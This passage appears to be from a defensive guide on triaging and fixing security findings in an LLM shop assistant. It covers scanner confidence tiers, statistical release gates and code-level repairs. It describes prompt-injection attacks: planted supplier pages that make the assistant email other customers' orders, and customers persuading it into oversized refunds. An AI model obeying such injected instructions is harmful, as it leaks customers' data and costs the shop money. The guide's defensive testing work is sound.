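    "artifactLocation": {"uri": "assistant.py"},
    "region": {"startLine": 9}}}],
  "partialFingerprints": {"primaryLocationLineHash": "a41c07d2:1"}
}
```

The last field is a fingerprint, which GitHub uses to recognise the same finding in later scans, even after edits have moved the line, according to its *SARIF support for code scanning*. This works only if the rule name and file path stay the same. If the developer moves `assistant.py` to another folder, GitHub closes the old alert and opens a new one, and someone may have to triage it again.

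Fingerprints don't merge reports from different tools, because each tool has its own rule names. Agent Audit removes duplicates among its own four scanners, but if another tool flags the same line, a person has to notice that both alerts describe the same problem.

SARIF works less well for red-team results, because GitHub does not display a result without a file location and the supplier-page leak has no single faulty line. The team could attach the finding to the email tool's code and put the success rate in the SARIF message.

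GitHub's pull-request checks can also miss new risks because they show an alert only if the change includes every line that the alert flags. For example, if a developer lets the assistant read a new website without changing line 9, the check shows no alert about the database, even though the change has opened a new route to it.

### Confidence and severity

Confidence is how likely a finding is to be real, and severity is how much harm it could do if it is. GitHub reads both from the SARIF file. A severity score above 9.0 counts as critical, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, and lower scores as low. A separate precision label records how often the rule is right. Both are set for each rule, not each finding, so the SQL rule has the same score whether the database holds customers' addresses or a list of public holidays.

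Agent Audit, the scanner by Zhang and colleagues, gives each finding its own confidence score and sorts the findings into four tiers:

| Tier | Confidence | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.92 or more | Act immediately |
| Warn | 0.60 to 0.92 | Probably a real problem |
| Info | 0.30 to 0.60 | For information |
| Suppressed | Below 0.30 | Probably a false alarm |

A finding starts with a score of 0.90 if it is inside a function that the code marks as a tool, and 0.55 if it is in an ordinary function. More than 20 adjustments can then change the score. For example, if the scanner recognises a check on the data, it multiplies the score by 0.20.

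In the assistant's code, `run_sql` is an ordinary function, so its SQL finding would start with a score of 0.55, in the "info" tier. If the developer marked the function as a tool, the finding would start at 0.90 and be a warning. If the developer then used Python's `isinstance()` to check that the query is a text string, Agent Audit would count the check as a guard and lower the score to 0.18. The finding would disappear, even though the check would block no SQL queries, because they are all text strings.

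Other adjustments might keep the finding from being suppressed, but the example shows why a team should read some of the suppressed findings before trusting the tiers. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by experiment. Precision was 98.5% on test files they wrote for the purpose and 87% on their benchmark of known vulnerabilities.

A scanner's first run on an old project may produce hundreds of findings. Agent Audit's baseline hides old findings, so the team can block new problems immediately and work through the old ones gradually. But the baseline would also hide the assistant's database permissions, which have been too broad from the start. It is safer to triage the severe findings first and give each of the others an owner and a review date.

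The *sarif_rust 0.3.0* documentation on Docs.rs lists SARIF fields for a result's baseline state and for suppressions. GitHub's list of the fields it uses includes neither, so the team should not assume that a dismissal recorded in the file will carry over to GitHub.

### Who dismisses a finding

Sometimes a scanner discards a finding before the team sees it. Promptfoo's scanner did not report LlamaIndex's unvalidated SQL, a publicly recorded vulnerability with a CVE identifier, until Schneider instructed it not to rely on the database's access controls. He defends the default setting because some teams want the model to be able to run even destructive queries, and because he wants everyone on a team to agree that each alert is real.

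The right setting depends on what the database account is allowed to do. The shop needs the stricter setting because its account is allowed to do almost anything. A good compromise would be to report such findings at a low tier and state the assumption, so that someone who knows the database can check it.

People outside a project may also disagree with its maintainers about which findings matter. Using TaintP2X, He and colleagues found 101 suspicious paths in 75 open-source projects and sent 40 reports to the maintainers, who had confirmed 7 and fixed 5 when the paper appeared. The researchers held back other findings mainly because an advisory already covered them, the harm was small, or the code was only a test or demonstration.

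Seven out of 40 reports is 18%, far below the scanner's 68% precision in the researchers' own check. Some of the other 33 may still have been correct, because the paper doesn't separate the reports maintainers rejected from those they never answered. The shop's team is better placed than an outside researcher to settle such reports, because it knows how the business uses the code and can insist on an answer.

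Triage also takes time. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Tencent, estimates that manual inspection takes 10 to 20 minutes per alarm, so 100 alarms would take about 25 hours. In that study, combining static analysis with a language model removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real bugs.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that coding agents can filter out most false alarms but may also suppress real vulnerabilities. In the Android kernel study, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, models that made the final decision missed 11 to 18 of the 40 confirmed bugs. They were still 2 to 5.5 percentage points more accurate overall than the method that missed none, because they dismissed more of the 160 false warnings among the 200. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of triage. The shop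 could use a model to sort the queue and require a person to close any severe finding.

### Severity when an attack works only sometimes

For dynamic findings, OWASP AI Exchange has a simple rule. An application fails a test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is. For agents, it also asks how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. The assistant's two main attacks compare like this:

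| | Supplier-page leak | Oversized refund |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A stranger gets a customer's order details | The shop loses money |
| Access the attacker needs | Control of text on a supplier's page | A chat window |
| Can the shop undo it? | No | Often, if staff act quickly |
| Does it last? | Yes, until someone cleans the page | One conversation at a time |
| Success rate | 3% | 5.5% |

The leak is worse than the refund attack, although it succeeds less often. It affects people who did nothing wrong, and the shop can't take the email back.

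A low success rate does not make the leak acceptable either. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calculates that an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. If customers' questions led the assistant to a planted page ten times a day, the attack would reach 392 attempts in under six weeks. Even if 200 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be 1.5%, which at ten attempts a day would mean about one leak a week.

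### A noisy gate

For less serious outcomes, a team may tolerate a low attack success rate and block a release only if the rate rises. Suppose an attack gets the assistant to recommend a rival shop in 4% of attempts, and the team accepts that rate. Its release gate runs the attack 100 times on each new build and fails the build if six or more attempts succeed.

If the success rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *k* successes in 100 independent runs is C(100, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(100 − *k*), where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of 100. The build's chance of passing is the sum of this for *k* = 0 to 5. At *p* = 4% the sum is 0.79, so an unchanged build fails 21% of the time. At *p* = 8% it is 0.18, so a build whose rate has doubled passes 18% of the time.

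With five such attacks in the gate, an unchanged build would fail at least one of them about 70% of the time. Developers would soon start rerunning failed builds. If they allow three tries, a build with an 8% rate has a 45% chance of passing.

More runs make the test more reliable. If the team runs the attack 400 times and fails the build when 24 or more succeed, the threshold is still 6%, but an unchanged build fails only 3% of the time and the worse build passes 5% of the time. At the 2.5 cents per message assumed earlier, 400 single-message runs cost $10.

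The team can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. To distinguish a 4% attack success rate from an 8% one, it keeps a score that starts at zero. Each successful attack adds 0.693, which is ln(0.08/0.04), and each failed one subtracts 0.043, which is ln(0.96/0.92). The build fails if the score reaches +2.94 and passes if it reaches −2.94, which keeps both error rates near 5%. Seventy failed attacks in a row are enough for a pass, and the test takes roughly 200 runs on average instead of 400.

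*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a testing tool that works this way and reports 78% fewer runs. The tool also has a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to decide. Bhardwaj warns that a full regression check could cost $25,000 to $75,000, assuming 5,000 agent runs at $5 to $15 each. The paper's own 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, about 3 cents each, which is much closer to the shop's costs.

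The team can attack the old and new builds side by side, so that a change in the test set or the judge affects both. This takes more runs than testing one build against a fixed limit, because both rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attack success from 4% to 8% at the 5% significance level, the team needs about 550 runs on each build. It should also keep one approved build as a fixed reference, or the rate could rise by one percentage point per release without any single comparison failing.

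*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte et al., 2026) describes a release gate for applications that answer questions from a document collection. The gate estimates the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than 3 percentage points lower than the old one's. By default, it blocks the release if that probability is at least 0.8 and sends it to a person for review if the probability is at least 0.5 but below 0.8. If an attack worked 4 times in 100 on the old build and 8 times in 100 on the new one, the probability would be about 0.6, so a person would have to review the release.

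In simulations, this gate still promoted 22% to 35% of the versions that had become worse, a modest improvement on the simple gate's 29% to 42%. The 3-point margin would also be too loose for data leaks, since a rise in the leak rate from 0% to 2% would probably pass.

The gate used by Zeloni and colleagues blocks a release after a single failure from a fixed list of serious ones, including leaked personal data and prompt-injection findings, regardless of the statistical results. It also never counts a missing result as a pass. Likewise, if the supplier's page fails to load during a test, the shop should record no result rather than count the attack as failed.

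The shop should apply zero tolerance only to outcomes that code can prevent, such as paying more than $100 on an order. If it blocked every build whose model ever followed an injected instruction, it might never release anything, and the team would be tempted to test less.

### A release gate in use

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate for an internal marketing assistant made up of eight agents. For four weeks, every merge into the main branch triggered a set of test conversations, which grew from 59 to 133. The gate checked five measures:

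| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a problem | At least 80% |
| Context kept in longer research conversations | At least 90% |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% |
| Answers citing evidence where they should | At least 80% |

The gate promoted a build that met all five thresholds, rolled back a build with any score below 70% of its threshold, and held the rest for human review. In 38 runs, it promoted 36 builds and rolled back the first two, in which only half of the relevant answers cited evidence. Both of those builds passed when Maiorano removed the evidence measure from the calculation, but removing the safety measure changed no decisions.

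The safety score may not have measured much. In the published results, every run with the same number of tests has the same safety score, such as 97% for all nine runs with 59 tests. Either the same few attacks succeeded every time, or the score hardly depended on the build. The 70% rule is also very lenient for safety, because the gate would hold only builds that failed 30% of their safety tests.

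To check the gate, two people rated 60 responses without seeing its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of the responses but with the gate on only 67% and 63%, little or no better than chance given the mix of passes and failures. Of the 20 responses the gate had failed, 16 were merely slow. A language-model judge rejected 9 of the 40 responses the gate had passed, for problems such as invented product features.

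Maiorano reports that no promoted build led to a later rollback, but promotion and rollback both depended on the same gate, and the system had no outside users who could have reported a failure. The study is good evidence that a team can run such a gate on every merge, taking about seven minutes each time, but weak evidence that the gate stops dangerous releases.

The follow-up, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026), covers 257 runs over about three months and adds simulated users who try to complete a task. Quality scores on the fixed questions barely correlated with success in those conversations. In one example, the agent correctly named the best option, but when the user asked it to apply that option, it pointed them to a settings page. For the shop, this suggests that passing a set of single-message attack tests is weak evidence of resistance to a ten-message argument over a refund.

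According to the follow-up, the response-time limit had also risen from 15 to 25 seconds as the test set grew. Four of the last five runs in the original study had taken more than 14 seconds. There may have been good reasons for the increase, but a limit does little to block releases if it is raised when builds approach it. The shop should write down its limits before testing and require someone other than the developer to approve any change.

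### Triaging the assistant's findings

The team merges two pairs of the seven reports on the assistant, which leaves five findings. The direct $101 call confirms the static report that the refund limit exists only in the prompt, and the direct query confirms the static report that the database account has too many privileges.

To find the causes, the team asks what single change would make each finding go away. If the account could read only the current customer's rows, the direct query would return nothing, and a planted page could not obtain anyone else's order. If the refund code rejected any payment that took an order's total above $100, the direct call would fail, and it would not matter how persuasive a customer was. Two causes therefore account for all five findings:

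| Finding | Evidence | Cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account can read and change every customer's rows | `GRANT` line, and a direct query that returned rows | Database account | Block |
| A supplier's page can leak another customer's order | 6 of 200 runs | Database account | Block |
| Model-written SQL reaches the database with no guard | Taint path | Database account | Accept once the account is restricted |
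| The $100 limit exists only in the prompt | No check in the code, and a direct call that paid $101 | Refund tool | Block |
| A persistent customer can win an oversized refund | 11 of 200 conversations | Refund tool | Block |

The SQL finding will never disappear, because the assistant is supposed to run queries that the model writes. The team can accept it on the condition that the account stays restricted, and reopen it if the nightly comparison shows that its permissions have changed. Someone who would answer for a leak should accept it, not the developer waiting to release.

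During triage, the team also finds a gap in the tests. Even if the assistant uses a restricted account, a planted page could contain instructions to email the current customer's order to a stranger. The red team's oracle checked only for the invented customer's order, so it would have missed this email. The team adds a test for any email to an address other than the customer's.

Blocking a release doesn't protect customers if the live assistant uses the same account and refund code. Until the fixes are live, the shop should send refunds to staff for approval and stop the assistant from reading supplier pages.

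## Fixing the cause and checking the fix

Triage showed that the order-support assistant's findings had two causes, the database account and the refund tool. Finding them was easy with seven reports, but in a larger application, whoever fixes the problem has to start from what the test recorded.

### From a finding to its cause

A static finding's file, line and path show the developer where a check could go, but not what the check should allow. The best repair may also be somewhere else. For example, the assistant's SQL path ends at `db.execute` on line 9, but the repair belongs in the database login.

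A dynamic finding comes with a transcript and a success rate. In each of the six successful supplier-page attacks, the transcript shows the assistant fetching a page, querying the database and emailing a stranger. A control at any of those steps could have stopped the leak, and the developer has to work out which one was missing. Reproducing the leak is slow, because at a 3% success rate it takes 33 runs on average.

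Ying, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTriage*, describe a tool that works from the recorded run instead and calls no model:

1. A small adapter for each agent program records events in a common format, such as outside text arriving, a tool call and its result.
2. The tool joins each call to its result by a shared identifier, so it does not mistake a proposed action for a completed one.
3. It picks the last completed sensitive action and follows the recorded links backwards, dropping everything unrelated.
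4. It compares the action with a policy that someone wrote before the run. If the action broke the policy, the tool names the missing defence and cites an event for each claim. If the evidence is missing, it gives no diagnosis.

It checks six defences in a fixed order: tool privileges, checks on the action, checks on the user's input, separation of untrusted content, protection of stored memory, and human confirmation.

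AgentTriage got the whole diagnosis right in 85.8% of 120 cases from five agent programs, judged against human reviewers' answers, compared with 68.3% for a language model reading the same records. In total, 3.6% of AgentTriage's claims lacked support in the record, and a diagnosis took about 6 to 12 milliseconds. AgentTriage was less reliable at naming the missing defence (an F1 score of 0.83, from only 30 cases). Ying and colleagues wrote the scenarios and used harmless test files, so real incidents may be harder to diagnose.

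For the supplier-page leak, AgentTriage would probably report a missing check on the email tool, because the assistant is allowed to send email but not to that address. It might not mention the database account. It also bases its diagnosis on the last completed action, so if the assistant emailed the stranger and then sent the customer an ordinary confirmation, the diagnosis could centre on the confirmation. The team would do better to run AgentTriage separately on each email and refund.

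Two of the five agent programs did not assign identifiers to their tool calls, so the adapters had to generate them. A team can avoid this by logging an identifier with every call and its result.

### Remedies that remove a flaw and remedies that make it rarer

| Remedy | Applied to the assistant | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower permissions | A database login that reads one customer's rows | Removes the leak of other customers' rows |
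| Validation at the dangerous operation | Refund code that checks the order's total | Removes the flaw if the check is right and covers every path |
| Sandboxing | Model-written SQL runs on a temporary copy of one customer's orders | The attack can still happen, but there is little to steal |
| Separating untrusted content from tools | A model call with no tools reads the supplier's page, and code accepts only a date from it | Removes the page's route to the tools, though the date may be false |
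| Human approval | Staff approve refunds | Lowers the rate |
| Input and output filters | A filter rejects pages that contain instructions | Lowers the rate |
| Prompt changes | The system prompt warns about instructions in web pages | Lowers the rate |
| Model change | The shop switches to a more resistant model | Lowers the rate until the next change |
| Accepting the risk | The shop tolerates limericks | None |

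He and colleagues point out weaknesses in several of these. Tired reviewers approve unsafe actions, filters rely on rules of thumb that attackers can get around, and attackers can still misuse tools the developer has approved. They also found that many developers had no defences.

Changing a prompt is the easiest fix, but developers seldom seem to need it. *SelfHeal* (2026), a study of bugs of all kinds in agent software, found that only 5% to 7% of fixes required a prompt change. For security, changing the text makes the most sense when the user of an MCP server cannot change its code. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with SpellSmith, which rewrites an MCP tool's description to name the sensitive operation, the parameters that might carry an attacker's text, and the requests to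 refuse. SpellSmith can also add a reflection step, an instruction for the model to reconsider each call before it runs.

They used 792 attack prompts covering 130 tools, with GPT-4o choosing the calls. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Tool description | No reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong weakness | 9.89% | 0.17% |
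| Warning about the weakness SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

These reductions are large, but a warning about the wrong weakness worked almost as well as a warning about the right one, so much of the benefit may come from making the model more cautious in general. A cautious model may also refuse legitimate calls, which the study's two metrics would not show because they count only attacks.

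Shi and colleagues argue that this approach is about as effective as repairing the code and much cheaper. But it leaves the vulnerable code in place, and the warning sits in the same prompt as the attacker's text. It seems most useful as a stopgap. The MCP flaws they studied took maintainers an average of 37.3 days to fix, and the unfixed ones had been public for an average of 92.3 days. Moving the $100 limit into the description of the assistant's refund tool might lower the 5.5% success rate, but the code still wouldn't enforce the limit.

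### Two checks that were not enough

Validation in code can also fail. AnyNode, the ComfyUI component with the incomplete list of forbidden functions, blocked Python's usual function for opening files but not a lower-level one that also opens them. Adding the missing function to the list would stop the attack by He and colleagues, but not attacks that use other functions missing from the list. They recommend listing what the code is allowed to do instead, or running it in a sandbox.

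The other case is gpt-engineer, a program that lets a model edit a codebase. To keep the model inside one working folder, it checked that every file path began with that folder's name. But a path can begin there and then contain steps that mean "go up one folder". The operating system follows those steps when it opens the file, after the check has passed, and He and colleagues got the program to create a file outside the folder this way. The fix is to resolve the path to its final location and then check that location. They also suggest asking a person to approve file changes.

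Neither check would have failed a simple test that tried only one forbidden function or an obviously wrong folder.

### Fixing the order-support assistant

The developer starts with the database. The application opens each conversation's connection with a temporary login that the database ties to one customer, and the login can only read that customer's orders. The shop uses PostgreSQL, where a query can change an ordinary session setting. If the developer took the shortcut of keeping one account and storing the customer's number in a setting that the database checks, the model's SQL could switch to another customer.

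The refund limit moves into the code, which in simplified form looks like this:

```python
def refund(session, order_id, amount):
    with lock_order(order_id, session.customer_id) as order:
        if amount <= 0 or order.refunded + amount > 100:
            raise RefundRefused
        order.refunded += amount
        payments.refund(order, amount)
```

The `session` comes from the customer's login, not from the model, so the function can refuse an order that belongs to somebody else. The function also adds earlier refunds to the new one, which stops two payments of $60. The lock makes simultaneous requests run one at a time, so they cannot both pass the check before either is recorded. The function rejects negative amounts because a negative refund would lower the running total and allow a larger payment later.

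The email tool no longer accepts an address. Code looks up the address in the logged-in customer's account. This fixes the vulnerability the team found during triage, in which a planted page could cause the tool to email the current customer's order to a stranger.

Order details could also leak through web requests. A planted page could contain an instruction to fetch a web address with the order details written into it, and whoever runs that site could read them in its logs. The developer therefore has code choose the supplier's address from the product record. For the same reason, the chat window should not load images from outside addresses.

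After these changes, a planted page can still make the assistant give a false delivery date or put a misleading sentence in the customer's email. The shop needs to run repeated attacks to measure these failures, and it may decide to accept them.

### Checking the fix

The refund limit needs only a few direct tests:

- A refund of $101 must fail.
- After a refund of $60, another $60 on the same order must fail.
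- A refund on another customer's order must fail.
- A refund of $100 on a new order must go through.

As with the red team's direct calls, one run of each test is enough. The last test guards against mistaking an outage for a fix, since the tool would also refuse $101 if the payment system were down.

*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) requires such a test. Each attack is paired with a positive control, an authorised action that must succeed in the same run. If the control fails, the result is "inconclusive". If the control succeeds and the attack fails, the result is "no violation observed", which is a weaker claim than "secure".

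Garware's main example is PraisonAI, an agent framework that could load and run a local tool file without the operator's permission. Its developers added a permission check to the loaders they knew about. In version 4.6.31, replaying the original attack showed no violation, but a different loading function reached the same operation without the check. That gap later received its own CVE identifier, and version 4.6.32 closed it.

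Published version numbers can mislead too. Some vulnerability databases implied that any release of CrewAI's file-writing tool after 1.10.2rc1 was safe, but Garware found that 1.11.0 was still vulnerable and observed no violation in 1.11.1.

PraisonAI is the only case in which Garware shows a replay passing while another path stays open, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. Shi and colleagues found that 4 of the 41 repaired MCP flaws (9.8%) were still exploitable, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from the security company Mandiant, recommends rerunning the original exploit to prove that a patch works. That is a good minimum, but PraisonAI's incomplete fix would have passed this test.

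The shop should also repeat the red team's attacks. If none of 200 supplier-page attacks now leaks anything, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1.5%, for that wording and that model. If the developer had only reworded the prompt and the rate had fallen from 3% to 1%, all 200 attacks would still fail 13% of the time. The direct refund tests support a much stronger conclusion, because their results don't depend on how persuasive the customer is, provided that every payment goes through `refund`.

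Repeating the refund conversations can check that condition. The model is no harder to persuade than before, so it will probably still request an oversized refund in about 11 of 200 conversations, and the log should contain a refusal by the code for each one. If the log contains no such requests, the attacks never reached the new check.

### Turning an attack into a regression test or a static rule

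*Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) splits red teaming into exploration, where testers look for attacks that work, and consolidation, where they turn selected attacks into repeatable tests. These tests join a frozen set that runs again whenever the model, the prompts, the search ranking or the document collection changes substantially. Zhou compares runs by whether each answer breaks a rule, not by whether its wording has changed.

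A successful attack on the assistant can produce up to three things. The whole attack goes into the model-based set, where the team tracks its success rate. The harmful tool call from the transcript becomes a test that needs no model, and the mistake in the code may become a static rule:

| Attack | Test without the model | Static rule |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized refund | Two $60 refunds on one order, of which the second must fail | Report any payment call outside `refund` |
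| Supplier-page leak | A query for the invented customer's order from another customer's login, which must return nothing | Report any email or web request whose destination comes from the model |
| Reply that promises money the shop does not owe | None, because the assistant calls no tool | None |

A static rule is worth writing when the same mistake could appear elsewhere. In PraisonAI, a rule that flagged every function that loads a local tool file without the permission check would probably have caught the loader the developers missed.

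A new test should fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. Otherwise, it may not be testing the flaw. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, applied this rule to variations on each known attack. They also replayed fixed attack text in place of a live model's output, so that a test would not pass just because the model happened to refuse. Their tests of normal features had to pass on both versions.

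### Repairs written by language models

Ma and colleagues built tests to measure how well AI agents repair code. The tests include 41 vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only through a language model and 75 ordinary ones in the same kind of software. Across 20 combinations of agent and model, the agents fixed an average of 25.8% of the language-model vulnerabilities and 36.6% of the ordinary ones.

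The best combination, OpenHands with GPT-5.2-Codex, almost closed the gap, fixing 22 of the 41 and 42 of the 75. Newer models would probably fix more. Even so, this combination fixed 15 of 20 flaws that involved running model-written code, but only 2 of 7 that involved running model-written queries and 2 of 7 that involved misusing tools. The assistant's problems are of the last two kinds. Correct repairs of the model-dependent flaws also changed more lines, with a median of 43 against 14 for the others.

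Most of the 469 failed attempts that produced a patch were partly successful. In 219 of them, the software kept working but the vulnerability remained, and in 120, the patch fixed the vulnerability but broke a feature. In one case, LlamaIndex let a model-written query create files through a database command. An agent's patch rejected every query containing the command's name, including harmless ones that used the word as a label. The developers' patch instead made the database engine refuse the action.

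Reported success rates vary a lot with the flaws and tests used. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that the PatchAgent system repaired more than 90% of 178 real vulnerabilities. PatchAgent checks its patches against a test suite, but a patch can pass such tests and still be unsafe. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied 1,030 repair runs by agents using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. Some patches passed the tests but omitted a security control, applied only part of a defence or added a new flaw. In the confirmed cases, language-model reviewers also missed the problem.

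Czarniak would let an agent propose a repair only as a pull request, which a person reviews after the tests have run. When the repair is to the assistant, the reviewer should check that it puts the refund limit in `refund` and doesn't just filter the model's reply.

### How long repairs take

Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* reports that the median time to resolve high-risk AI findings in the company's penetration tests rose from 19 days in 2025 to 36 days in 2026. Over the same period, the share of these findings that customers resolved reached 38%. Cobalt's 2025 report, *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, gave 21% for flaws in generative-AI applications, though the two categories may not match exactly.

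Cobalt's explanation is that customers fixed the easy problems first and have now started on the hard ones. This is plausible, because the median resolution time covers only resolved findings, so a team can keep it low by leaving the difficult ones open. A team should therefore also track the age of its open findings.

According to Cobalt, many AI findings stay open because the problem is in the model, which security staff often cannot fix. That may be true of findings about the model's own behaviour. The assistant's five findings can all be fixed in the shop's own code and database, so the shop does not have to wait for the model's provider.
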